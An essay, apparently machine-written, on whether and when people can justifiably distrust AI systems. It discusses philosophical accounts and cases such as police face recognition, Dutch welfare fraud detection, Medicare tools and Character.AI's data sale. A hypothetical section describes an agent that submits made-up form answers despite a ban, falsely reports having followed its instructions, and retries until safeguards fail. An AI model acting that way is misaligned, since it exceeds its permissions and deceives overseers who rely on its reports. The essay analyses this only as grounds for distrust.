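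Laux and colleagues also doubt that anyone can establish trustworthiness before a system goes on sale. They think it depends on how an institution uses the system over time, on continuing checks, and on whether the institution answers for mistakes. It makes sense for a law to require acceptable risks in advance, since nobody can wait years to find out whether a medical device is safe, but this does not justify calling every system that meets the requirement trustworthy.

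It is also unclear whether the label will produce trust. Laux and colleagues report that people who trust the institutions managing a risk tend to find that risk more acceptable, but researchers do not know which causes which. If people accept a risk because they trust the regulator, the law will reassure only those who already trust its enforcers. Groups that have faced discrimination may reasonably distrust signals of trustworthiness that most other people accept.

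The EU passed the Act in 2024. Its first article still states the aim of promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, according to *Beyond Trustworthy AI*. The final text does more for affected people than the proposal did, for instance by giving them a right to an explanation of some decisions. High-risk systems must carry the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles sold in the EU. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the mark as a kind of heuristic, a shortcut for people who cannot inspect a system themselves. For the insurance customer, the mark would be some evidence that the health score meets the legal requirements, but she would still not know whether the insurer will use the score in a way that leaves her worse off.

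Research on trust in AI has not moved far from such lists. Piehl, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Between map and maze*, reviewed 82 papers on trust in healthcare AI. Thirty treated trust as a matter of meeting principles such as explainability and transparency. Eleven mentioned overtrust or undertrust, which presupposes a right amount of trust, but Piehl and colleagues found the question of who decides that amount unaddressed. Their review covers only papers about healthcare professionals, because they largely decide whether a clinic uses AI. That is sensible for studying adoption, but it leaves out patients, who may have different reasons for distrust.

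## 2012 to 2026: whether a machine can be distrusted or only the people behind it

Computer scientists often speak of trusting or distrusting a system. Some philosophers think this is a category mistake, because only the people behind the system can be trusted or distrusted. If they are right, a customer who says she distrusts her health score probably means that she distrusts her insurer.

### The case against trusting machines

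The philosopher Thomas Metzinger belonged to the expert group behind the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. In 2019 he called the group's guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) traces this objection to the distinction between trust and reliance that Baier and others drew. Metzinger also worried that good, robust AI would help an unethical company or government behave unethically more effectively.

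*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) gives the most detailed version of the argument. On what Ryan calls the rational account, trusting people means predicting that they will do something, whatever their motives. The affective account adds that they must act out of good will and be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. On the normative account, they must have an obligation and be open to blame if they fail. AI meets the conditions of the rational account, because people can be confident in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. It fails the affective account because it has no feelings and so cannot have good will towards anyone, and it fails the normative account because it cannot take responsibility for what it does.

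Ryan then argues that the rational account describes only reliance. In an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. Women who know this can predict his behaviour, but they don't trust him, so he can disappoint them but not betray them. By the same reasoning, accurately predicting what a machine will do does not amount to trusting it.

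The argument covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, and many systems now do far more varied work. This only partly weakens the argument, which depends on what a system can feel and be held responsible for, not on how many tasks it can do. Some philosophers who restrict trust to agents still allow that machines could qualify. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Karen Jones's remark that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted".

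Ryan and Freiman both worry that anthropomorphism, ascribing human qualities to things that lack them, will shift blame from people to machines. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to take responsibility for its actions. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car's software made the decision. Joanna Bryson, whose argument Freiman reports, points out that institutions are also complex and autonomous, yet people can hold them to account, often because institutions keep records of who did what. Schneier, in *AI and Trust*, predicts that people will think of AI systems as friends when they are services, and that the corporations controlling them will take advantage of the confusion.

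### What follows for distrust

If people cannot trust a machine, it seems they cannot distrust one either. Ryan does not think the argument gives anyone a reason to distrust AI, because people can rely on things in many ways that involve neither trust nor distrust.

Hawley's commitment account leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a developer promised an insurer that its health score would be accurate to within two percentage points, and the insurer promised its customers fair prices. If the score overstates risk by ten points, the insurer has reason to distrust the developer. A customer has reason to distrust the insurer if it keeps using the score, and perhaps the developer too, since Hawley does not require that the promise was made to the person who distrusts. The software made no promise, so on this account nobody can distrust it.

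However, trust may demand more than distrust does. King, on Krishnamurthy's reading, had to be sure of people's motives to trust them, but only had to expect injustice to distrust them. Similarly, a machine might be unable to earn trust and still deserve distrust. (Ryan could answer that a machine has no duty to act justly, so it cannot fail in one.)

Some doubts about an object are also hard to restate as doubts about its makers. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, gives the example of climbers deciding whether to trust an old rope. The manufacturer's good intentions matter little to them, because they need to know whether this rope is still sound after years of use. Nguyen adds that the people who build machine learning systems often do not understand how those systems work internally.

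### Trust that comes before choice

Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher from the EU expert group, took a different view of trust in a 2012 article on robots. Paaßen and colleagues cite him for the idea that people often trust without deciding to. Trust can be an attitude that they have before they reflect, and one they need in order to act within a community. He accepts that machines do not meet the usual criteria for trust between people. But in Ryan's summary, he thinks that machines can appear to us as "quasi-others" and so receive a kind of "quasi trust". For example, a patient who talks to a care robot every day may come to trust it without assessing it.

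Ryan calls this misplaced trust, but misplaced trust is still trust, as when someone trusts a fraudster. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, argues that people do trust inanimate objects, such as a ladder to hold their weight. So even if Ryan's argument shows that people *should* not trust machines, it does not show that they *cannot*. And if they can trust a machine, they can presumably distrust one too.

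Coeckelbergh's view leaves open whether the patient's trust is justified. Sweeney (2023) accepts that people take a trusting attitude to social robots, but holds that this trust must rest on an independent judgement of whether the product is reliable. The robot's friendliness would not be enough, since a manufacturer can also give an unreliable robot a friendly voice.

Paaßen and colleagues expect healthy distrust to become harder as people grow more emotionally attached to a system. People also talk to their cars, but conversational AI replies in human language. Paaßen and colleagues ask whether healthy distrust should counterbalance the tendency to see AI as human, but leave the question open. It probably should when people believe a system mainly because of its manner.

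### Distrust as questioning

Nguyen argues that people can trust even objects that do not seem human. On this account, trust is an attitude of not questioning that something will do what we need it to do. People with this attitude tend to accept immediately that the thing will work and to set aside doubts about it. They usually trust the pavement this way, and one uneven slab does not change that. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, they test the ground before each step, even though they still have to put their weight on it. Nguyen calls this actively questioning attitude distrust. People can also be neutral, neither resisting questions nor looking for them.

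Nguyen describes being hit head-on by a driver who lost control on a narrow country highway. Afterwards, Nguyen thought no less of the average driver's good will and relied on other drivers as much as before, but could no longer stop worrying about them.

The account also responds to Baier's point that we do not feel betrayed by objects. Nguyen thinks we can feel betrayed by them if we have made them part of how we think and act. We are annoyed if a bookshelf collapses, but we react more sharply when our car's steering fails, much as we do when our own memory fails. Nguyen does not claim that objects deserve moral criticism, and offers the account to supplement theories of trust between people.

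Suppose an insurance clerk has copied health scores into letters for a year without questioning them. After a few odd results, she starts to compare each score with the customer's file. She now distrusts the software in Nguyen's sense, though she need not suspect its developer of anything. A customer who never took her score for granted can distrust the software from the start.

But distrust does not always involve questions. A driver who knows his fuel gauge is stuck on "full" ignores it and counts the miles instead. Most people would say he distrusts the gauge, although he has stopped asking whether it is right. Schul, Mayo and Burnstein, whom Paaßen and colleagues quote, describe distrust as a state that arises when we seem unable to take appearances at face value. This definition fits both the driver and the clerk better.

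*Keep Trusting*, a defence of the term "trustworthy AI", treats trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a shared core. This suggests a compromise in which distrust also has two forms. Both would involve a wary refusal to take something at face value, but only distrust of people would involve resentment and a sense of betrayal.

### When to withhold deference

Nobody has time to question every output, so people also need to know when to question one. Lange (2025) addresses this in *Epistemic Deference to AI* without assuming anything about a system's motives. He rejects *AI preemptionism*, the view that people should replace their own reasons with the output of a system that has a better record than they do.

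An example shows why that view is attractive. Suppose a system that answers yes or no is right on 95 of 100 scans, a doctor is right on 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 23 scans, and the system will be right on 19 of those. If the doctor overrules it whenever she disagrees, she will get 80 scans right instead of 95.

Lange objects that the doctor may have evidence that the system lacks. In his view, she should defer to a system with a proven advantage by default, but withhold or revisit her deference in any of these situations:

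- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable
- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it
- she has reasons of her own that it plausibly did not consider

Suppose these conditions apply to three of the four scans that only the doctor gets right, and to two of the nineteen that only the system gets right. If she overrules the system in those five cases, she gets 96 scans right. If the conditions applied to four of the nineteen instead of two, she would get 94 right. The benefit therefore depends on how well the conditions pick out the system's mistakes.

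Lange says his account explains when mistrust of AI is justified, and he thinks few current systems would easily meet its requirements for deference. But a person can withhold deference without distrusting the system. If the doctor knows about an old operation that the system could not have taken into account, she has reason to overrule it this time but not to doubt its next answer. A record of bias, however, would lower her opinion of the system itself. The account also covers only what to believe, and an insurance customer could accept her score as accurate and still distrust what the insurer will do with it.

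### Distrust without bad intentions

Lewicki and colleagues' definition of distrust included a tendency to suspect sinister intentions. Paaßen and colleagues think that applying this definition directly to AI would mean treating a system as a human-like agent. They argue that healthy distrust should not require this, and that reasons to distrust AI typically arise without negative intentions.

This is plausible for software like the health score, which has no intentions towards anyone, but less clear for the people who use it. An insurer can profit from scores that are too high without wishing its customers ill, but it bears some blame if it knows about the errors and leaves them uncorrected. Paaßen and colleagues also write that AI systems are often part of oppressive or exploitative practices, which some people may well intend. They do not count cases, so "typically" is a judgement rather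 than a finding.

Distrust can be directed at people even when nobody intends harm. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, describe trust in AI as a moral relationship between people, mediated by AI. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which relationships with others make someone a person. A user of an AI system has indirect relationships with its developers, deployers and even lawmakers. If designers encourage an emotional attachment that deceives the user, they violate norms of honesty and respect.

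On this view, mistrust can be a legitimate response to structural injustice, even if the system meets every formal requirement. People who have experienced surveillance or discrimination do not need to identify a wrongdoer before they distrust the next system. Amugongo and colleagues therefore want developers to work with communities over the long term and to document whom they consulted. But when so many people are part of the relationship, each can say that another is responsible, and a customer charged the wrong premium still has to find out who will correct it.

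### When a system works around its limits

To test the claim on a system that acts by itself, suppose a developer tries out an AI agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. The agent has to collect information from public websites but may not send anything to them. One website shows its information only to people who fill in a form. The agent makes up answers and submits them instead of stopping.

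The developer notices only weeks later, and the public authority that runs the website complains about the delay. The developer then cuts off the agent's internet access.

In further tests, the agent reports that it followed its instructions, but the record of its actions shows that it did not. The developer decides not to release the agent.

The developer did not want any of this, so the example fits Paaßen and colleagues' claim as far as human intentions are concerned, though an invented case cannot show that such reasons are typical. Unlike the insurance customer, who had reason to distrust the company behind a score that worked as designed, the agent's own developer has reason to distrust the agent itself.

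Ryan would blame the developer if it lacked adequate procedures. That fits the authority's complaint about the delay, but it fits the developer's own precautions less well. The developer cuts off internet access to guard against what the agent might do, and it would be odd to describe this only as the developer's distrust of itself. Its staff may doubt their training methods, but they hold back this particular agent because of how it has behaved.

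Ryan could still reply that the developer has merely stopped relying on the agent, as a building manager takes a faulty lift out of service. But an agent, unlike a lift, may look for another way to do what it has been prevented from doing. Suppose two independent safeguards each miss one in ten random errors, so that together they miss one in a hundred. If an agent keeps trying after each failure, and every attempt has the same one-in-a-hundred chance of getting past both, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is about 18 per cent.

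A model that misleads its testers also makes good test results weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. In terms of Schul, Mayo and Burnstein's contrast between a slot machine and a deceiver, software can resemble the deceiver in what it does, whether or not it has a deceiver's motives. A tester can count how often a model's reports contradict the record of its actions without deciding whether it *meant* to mislead anyone.

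It therefore makes sense to distrust such a system itself, in the sense of being wary of it, checking its reports and limiting what it can do. This does not require believing that it bears anyone ill will. Resentment would be harder to justify, because the system would have to be able to understand an obligation and answer for breaking it.

### The target of distrust

If an insurer's AI claims agent gets around a rule against opening customers' full medical files, Ryan and Freiman would direct distrust at the insurer and the developer. Hawley's account would limit it to whichever of them had a commitment to protect the files, while Amugongo and colleagues would extend it to others, such as the lawmakers who set the rules for such agents.

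The other views allow people to distrust the agent as well. On Coeckelbergh's view, a customer who chats with the agent may come to distrust it much as she would distrust a human clerk. On Nguyen's view, an employee distrusts the agent once she starts to question what it does with each claim. Lange would have her ask which of its answers she still has reason to accept.

Problems with the agent and with the insurer call for different remedies. New software might stop the agent from opening the files, but it would not give the insurer a reason to protect its customers' privacy, and more honest management would not make the agent obey the rule. The customer may have good reason to distrust both, though only the insurer can owe her an apology. Paaßen and colleagues allow for both kinds of distrust because they treat the usage practice as the thing being distrusted, and that practice includes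 the agent, the company and what the company uses the agent for.

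## 2016 to 2026: AI systems distrusted because of who used them and for what

Paaßen and colleagues rely mainly on an invented insurer, so they can assume that its software works perfectly. In real cases, people often doubt both a system and the people who use it. To find out how much each doubt matters, we can ask how much distrust would remain if engineers fixed every fault in the system.

### Police face recognition

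Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and looks for stored faces with similar numbers. Police may search a database for a face from a security video, or point live cameras at a street and compare passers-by with a watchlist. In *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), Clare Garvie and colleagues at Georgetown University estimated that American police could search photos of about half the country's adults. Many of these people were in the databases only because they had applied for a driving licence.

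The public debate soon turned to accuracy. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from their face, using photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The worst program was wrong about 34.7 per cent of the darker-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men. The study was only indirect evidence about police searches, because the programs did not identify anyone. More direct evidence came in 2019, when the US standards agency NIST tested 189 programs that compare faces. Many wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often in some ethnic groups than in others, though a few showed hardly any difference.

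Paaßen and colleagues cite *Gender Shades* as an example of good reasons to distrust a system that fulfils its technical purpose. The example is not ideal, because a program that misclassifies a third of darker-skinned women does not fulfil its purpose for them. A design checklist that covers discrimination would have exposed this failure if someone had tested the software on enough different faces.

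NIST found that the best programs failed to find the right person in 4 per cent of searches in 2014 and in only 0.2 per cent in 2018. But police do not always use the best programs. In December 2025 the British government published tests of the software police used to search their national database. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match for 0.04 per cent of white people, 4 per cent of Asian people and 5.5 per cent of Black people. For Black women, the figure was 9.9 per cent.

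Police can choose how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match. According to *The Guardian*, British police leaders ordered a stricter setting to reduce the bias but withdrew the order a month later, after forces complained about losing leads. The stricter setting had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. The police knew the software was biased and chose the setting that made the bias worse. The government said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant bias in tests. That should help, but the police had still chosen more leads over fewer false matches.

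False facial recognition matches have put innocent people in jail. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches. Software had matched a blurry still from a shop's security video with his old driving licence photo. The police then showed a set of photos to a security contractor who had seen only the video, and she picked Williams. Her choice did little to confirm the match, because the software had chosen Williams for his resemblance to the thief, and a person who compared him with the same video was likely to see that resemblance too.

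Detroit police also arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, although nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. In January 2025, *The Washington Post* counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. It found that basic police work, such as checking alibis, would have cleared most of them. The true number is probably higher, because police do not always tell defendants that they used the software. We cannot calculate an error rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many searches police run, but they support the worry that officers would treat a match as proof.

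Better accuracy reduces this danger for each search but not necessarily for the public. Suppose 400 of the faces police search for each year are not in the database. If the software wrongly offers a candidate in 5 per cent of those searches, it produces 20 false leads. A better program with an error rate of 0.5 per cent would produce only 2. But if police respond to the better program by running 20 times as many searches, it will produce 40.

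Live facial recognition cameras can be very accurate. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 their cameras scanned more than three million faces, gave ten false alerts and led to 962 arrests. Eight of the false alerts concerned Black people, which is a reason to keep testing, although ten cases are few and the number also depends on where the police park their camera vans. People who worry only about being mistaken for a criminal have little to fear at this error rate, and robbery victims may welcome the arrests.

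Other people worry about being recognised correctly. Police in Cardiff used facial recognition to scan Ed Bridges while he was out shopping and again at a protest against an arms fair. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The court also found that the police had not done enough to check whether the software was biased. New software could remove any bias, but officers would still be just as free to decide whom to look for. A more accurate system would be worse for a protester who fears that the police will keep a record of who attended.

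People often cannot avoid the system either. In 2025, the news site 404 Media published a US government document about a phone app that immigration officers use to scan faces in the street. The document said that people could not decline a scan and that the government would keep the photos for 15 years, even those of citizens.

The rules now differ widely between places. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based only on a match. The EU has banned most live face recognition by police in public places since February 2025, with exceptions for serious crimes and missing people. The British government announced in January 2026 that it would increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50. A London resident therefore has less reason to fear a false match than in 2018, but who is on the watchlist now matters more.

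### Dutch welfare fraud detection

In the Netherlands, people distrusted the fraud-detection system SyRI without any evidence that it made mistakes. A 2014 law allowed public bodies to combine their records on taxes, benefits, housing, debts and much else, and SyRI used the combined data to flag people who might be committing fraud. The authorities used it only in poorer neighbourhoods. They did not tell residents when it flagged them, and they kept the method secret, partly because they feared fraudsters would adapt to it.

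When residents of two districts in Rotterdam learned about SyRI, they protested together with a trade union, and the mayor stopped the project there in 2019. The residents could not know whether SyRI was accurate, but they knew that the state was searching their neighbourhoods and not richer ones, and that they could not check the result. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported the same year that SyRI had not yet uncovered a single case of fraud.

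Civil rights groups took the state to court. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life, because the system was not transparent enough for anyone to verify. The court said there was a risk of discrimination, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated. It could not judge whether the state had dealt with that risk, because it did not know the system's method. The government did not appeal.

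SyRI's secrecy was also a design flaw, though a deliberate one. Publishing the method would have met part of the residents' complaint, but it would not have explained why the state looked for fraud only among the poor. The authorities could have answered that benefit fraud is more common where more people receive benefits, but that reasoning applies less well to tax fraud, which SyRI also searched for.

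The childcare benefits scandal involved another system and another agency, but it showed what the state would do to the people it flagged, which the judgment could not show. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to give applications for childcare benefit a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), nobody told these officials why an application had scored highly. The model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and the Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

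Any serious check for discrimination would have found that flaw. But most of the damage came from what the authority did after an official found a problem. If parents could not prove that they had paid their own small share of the childcare costs, the authority demanded the whole benefit back. A hypothetical family that received €10,000 a year for three years but could not document a €200 contribution would owe €30,000. The authority often refused to let such parents pay in instalments because it regarded them as fraudsters. The repayment rule would still have ruined families if the model had been perfectly fair, though not the same ones.

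Some cases did not begin with a score from the model. In one of the best known, officials suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud and stopped the benefits of about 300 parents who used it. The model alone therefore did not cause the scandal. It was one of several ways in which an institution that expected fraud chose people to investigate, and the institution then treated small mistakes as proof that its suspicions were right.

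Amnesty also describes a conflict of interest. The government expected its efforts to catch fraud to pay for themselves, so the authority had a reason to recover as much money as possible, whether or not the parents had cheated. This resembles the insurer's incentive to overcharge, except that parents who needed childcare could not go to a different authority. They could appeal, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the rule that they had to repay everything. In 2015 the Dutch system had appeals, courts and a parliament, all the institutionalised distrust that Sztompka recommended, yet a parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents.

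The parents' distrust thus proved well founded. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Nearly 70,000 parents have applied for compensation, and the state has recognised more than half of them as victims. The scandal is less direct evidence about SyRI. It shows that the residents of Rotterdam were right not to assume that the state would treat a flag only as a reason to look more closely. It does not prove that SyRI itself would have treated anyone unjustly, since the state abandoned the system.

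Dutch people must now decide how much this record should count against new systems. An act that took effect in 2025 again lets public bodies pool personal data to find crime and fraud, and its critics call it "Super SyRI". Some of the same bodies will use it for similar purposes, so distrust of the act is not simply the spillover that Karen Jones describes. But the government has also changed some of its practices, for example by starting a public register of its algorithms. A citizen who wants to give the government a fair chance could look at whether the new partnerships publish how they choose people, and at what they do when they are wrong.

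### American health cover: nH Predict

Medicare is the public health insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over and for some disabled people. More than half of its members get their coverage from private insurers, through plans called Medicare Advantage. The government pays these insurers a largely fixed amount for each member, so they keep more money if they pay for less care.

UnitedHealth, the country's largest insurer, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in a nursing home or at home after leaving hospital. The tool compared each patient with records of millions of earlier patients. UnitedHealth acquired it in 2020 when it bought naviHealth, the company that ran it. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint,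 the insurer stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days, although his doctors thought he needed more, and his family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for about a year.

The success rate of appeals does not establish nH Predict's error rate, because few patients appeal. The complaint alleges an error rate of over 90 per cent because patients who appealed against a refusal won more than nine times out of ten, but it also puts the share of patients who appeal at about 0.2 per cent. Of 10,000 refusals, patients would then appeal against 20 and win at least 18 of those appeals, and we would know nothing about the other 9,980 refusals. Patients probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate among the rest is likely to be lower than 90 per cent, but it could still be high. Appeals also succeed often at other insurers. The health policy organisation KFF found that patients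 and doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of requests refused by Medicare Advantage plans in 2023, and that insurers reversed 81.7 per cent of the refusals that were appealed.

The figures look bad for the insurers even if they show little about the tool. Even with accurate software, a company that knows few patients appeal can save money by wrongly refusing coverage and reversing only the refusals that someone contests.

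An accurate forecast can also do harm if an insurer treats it as a limit. Suppose three similar patients need 10, 14 and 27 days of care. A tool that forecasts 17 days for each of them is exactly right on average. If the insurer stops paying on day 17, it avoids paying for ten days of care that the third patient needs and spends nothing extra on the other two. A test of the tool's average accuracy would not reveal this problem. According to a 2023 investigation by the medical news site STAT, managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the forecast, which is about four hours for a 17-day stay.

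UnitedHealth answered that the tool only helps staff to plan a patient's care and that doctors decide on cover under Medicare's rules. If so, the tool may have had little to do with the decision to refuse Lokken cover. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth refused 10.9 per cent of requests for care after hospital in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. This supports distrust of the insurer, but it doesn't show how much of the increase was due to nH Predict. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue those about breach of contract. These depend on whether the insurer left decisions to software after promising that its clinical staff would make them.

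### American health cover: the WISeR pilot

Members of traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, seldom needed permission before treatment. In January 2026, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, began testing such a requirement, called prior authorisation, in six states under the name WISeR. Its announcement, *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), describes a six-year model that uses technology to reduce fraud, waste and abuse. The first 17 services to require it include steroid injections into the spine for pain, deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS to add prior authorization for traditional Medicare services*.

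CMS chose six technology companies to do the reviews, partly for their experience with private plans such as Medicare Advantage, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Each company covers one state. Under CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, a company can earn a payment for each review that ends in a denied claim if the claim did not meet Medicare's criteria. The payment is a share of what Medicare would have paid, adjusted for the company's accuracy and speed. According to the National Law Review, the companies receive only a percentage of the savings.

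To use invented figures, suppose a company receives 10 per cent of what Medicare saves and reviews 1,000 claims of $5,000 each. If 100 of the claims break Medicare's rules and the company refuses only those, it earns 100 × $500 = $50,000. If it also refuses 50 valid claims and nobody notices, it earns $75,000. The adjustment for accuracy would have to cut that payment by a third to remove the gain, and CMS can adjust only for mistakes it finds. A flat fee for each review would remove this financial reason to refuse claims.

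The companies' incentive is therefore a matter of public record, but doctors have incentives too. A surgeon who is paid for each operation has a reason to recommend operations that patients don't need. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use to treat wounds, ranged from $143 per person in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma. Differences in both price and use account for the gap, and people in Oklahoma are very unlikely to have nearly five times as many wounds. Some refusals will save taxpayers money and spare patients a pointless procedure.

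As safeguards, CMS also requires a licensed clinician to review a request before the company can refuse it, and patients keep their right to appeal. How much this review helps depends on whether the clinician has time to disagree with the software and whether the company, which employs the clinician, welcomes disagreement.

A patient cannot easily avoid the reviews. Her doctor may decline to ask for permission in advance, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. She could switch to a private plan, but she would probably face more reviews there.

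WISeR is the case most like the invented insurer, because distrust of it rests almost entirely on how the government pays the companies. Even if the software passed a checklist in all six states, this reason for distrust would remain. By Hardin's reasoning, the payment incentive justifies checks. CMS could find out whether the companies refuse valid claims by having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals in each state, including those that nobody appealed. WISeR is due to run until the end of 2031, so patients who distrust it now are responding to the incentive, without a record to confirm or refute their suspicion.

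### Character.AI: the same model under a new owner

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, often ones created by other users. Many users told these characters about their loneliness, relationships or thoughts of suicide. Users spent an average of two hours a day on the platform, according to a government filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

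People had reasons to distrust the company long before its sale. Several families sued it, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to their children's suicides or mental illness. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in 2025 and settled several of the lawsuits early in 2026. These complaints concerned what the chatbots said to children, so they were largely about design.

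On 12 October 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy and said it would look for a buyer. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it told users that its privacy policy still protected their information and reminded them that they could delete their accounts. The policy allowed the company to transfer personal data if someone bought it, though a reader could easily take the update to mean that their chats would stay where they were. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that the company had changed it on 1 July, while already trying to sell its assets.

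The chatbots had assured users of more privacy than the policy did. According to the same filing, one chatbot told users who asked whether their conversations were private that it would share nothing without their explicit permission. Bryan Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes another that posed as a therapist and told testers that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me". A chatbot cannot commit itself in Hawley's sense, but the company could have stopped its product from giving such assurances, and a user who relied on them has good reason to blame the company. The assurances were also a design flaw, which anyone could have found by asking a chatbot about privacy and then reading the policy.

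Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November, and a day later Character.AI picked it as the lead bidder for the platform and its data, at $10 million. Character.AI at first tried to keep secret who was backing the bidder, but the judge made it disclose this before approving the bidder. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The contract required the chats to move to the buyer without any further consent from users, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

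The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), it would cover the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belonged to minors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the buyer would also get users' internet addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it had flagged. If a person had told a chatbot about an eating disorder, the buyer could thus own a record of it.

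The states' main complaint was that nothing in the contract limited what the buyer could do with all this. The buyer would not have to delete a user's data on request, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, a statement from Oregon's justice department. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Smalley quotes, had said in October that a buyer would be bound by the old privacy policy unless users agreed to a change. The states' account is the better guide to the contract's terms because they had read it, while she spoke before it existed. The conditions that the court attaches to the sale will determine what the buyer may do.

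On 2 December, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is a sale of data to a data buyer. It says the buyer will keep the platform running and needs the chats so that users can continue where they left off. This is plausible, since users might well leave if their characters' memories were empty. The company also said that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. That meets one of the states' strongest objections, at least for children whose age the company knows. The statement adds that the buyer is committed to high standards of safety and privacy, but the seller wrote it and wants the court to approve the deal.

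As of 5 December, the court had not done so. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the year.

This case is a useful test of the idea of healthy distrust because the AI models pass to the new owner along with the chats. An evaluation of the models would give the same results in January as in September, and a certificate for them would be just as accurate. Yet a user who was content to confide in a character in September might reasonably stop in January, because someone else will be able to read what she wrote and decide what to do with it.

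It is less clear whether she should *distrust* the new owner, because it has no record of running a chatbot, good or bad. The reasons for distrust come from the sale. The bidder was one day old, its backers were secret, and the contract set no limits on how the data could be used. The buyer could resolve much of this last problem by binding itself to honour deletion requests and never resell the chats.

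A company whose chatbots promised confidentiality agreed to hand the conversations to someone else, which fully confirmed one worry. The worry that the buyer will misuse the conversations remains a prediction. Unlike a Dutch parent or a Medicare patient, an adult user who hears about the sale could act on that worry by deleting her account before the sale closes. A user who comes back in February may be too late to do so.

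### The grounds compared

A design flaw was at work in three of the four cases. Face recognition made more errors for some groups, the Dutch benefits model used nationality, and Character.AI's chatbots gave false assurances about privacy. In the American health cases, nobody has established one: the accuracy of nH Predict is in dispute, and the objection to WISeR does not depend on its software. Removing the flaws would have spared many people, but each case also contains at least one ground that better software would leave in place. (Whether one can always separate a system's design from its context is a further question, since a police force's choice of setting belongs a little to both.)

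| Ground for distrust | Police face recognition | Dutch fraud detection | US health cover | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design flaw | Yes: more false matches for some groups | Yes: nationality raised the benefits score; SyRI's method was secret | Disputed for nH Predict; none shown for WISeR | Yes: chatbots promised privacy; families allege harmful chats |
| Conflict of interest | Some: a looser setting gave police more leads | Yes: recovered money was to pay for the fraud hunt | Yes: insurers keep what they do not spend; WISeR companies earn from refusals | Yes: the company raised money by selling the platform with its chats |
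| No way out | Yes: people cannot avoid street cameras or licence photos | Yes: families needed the benefit and could not see their scores | Mostly: few patients appeal, and WISeR covers whole states | Weak: adults could delete their accounts before the sale |
| The institution's record | Wrongful arrests after skipped checks | Very strong since the benefits scandal | Rising refusals at UnitedHealth; no record yet for WISeR | Lawsuits over children; a privacy policy changed during the search for a buyer |
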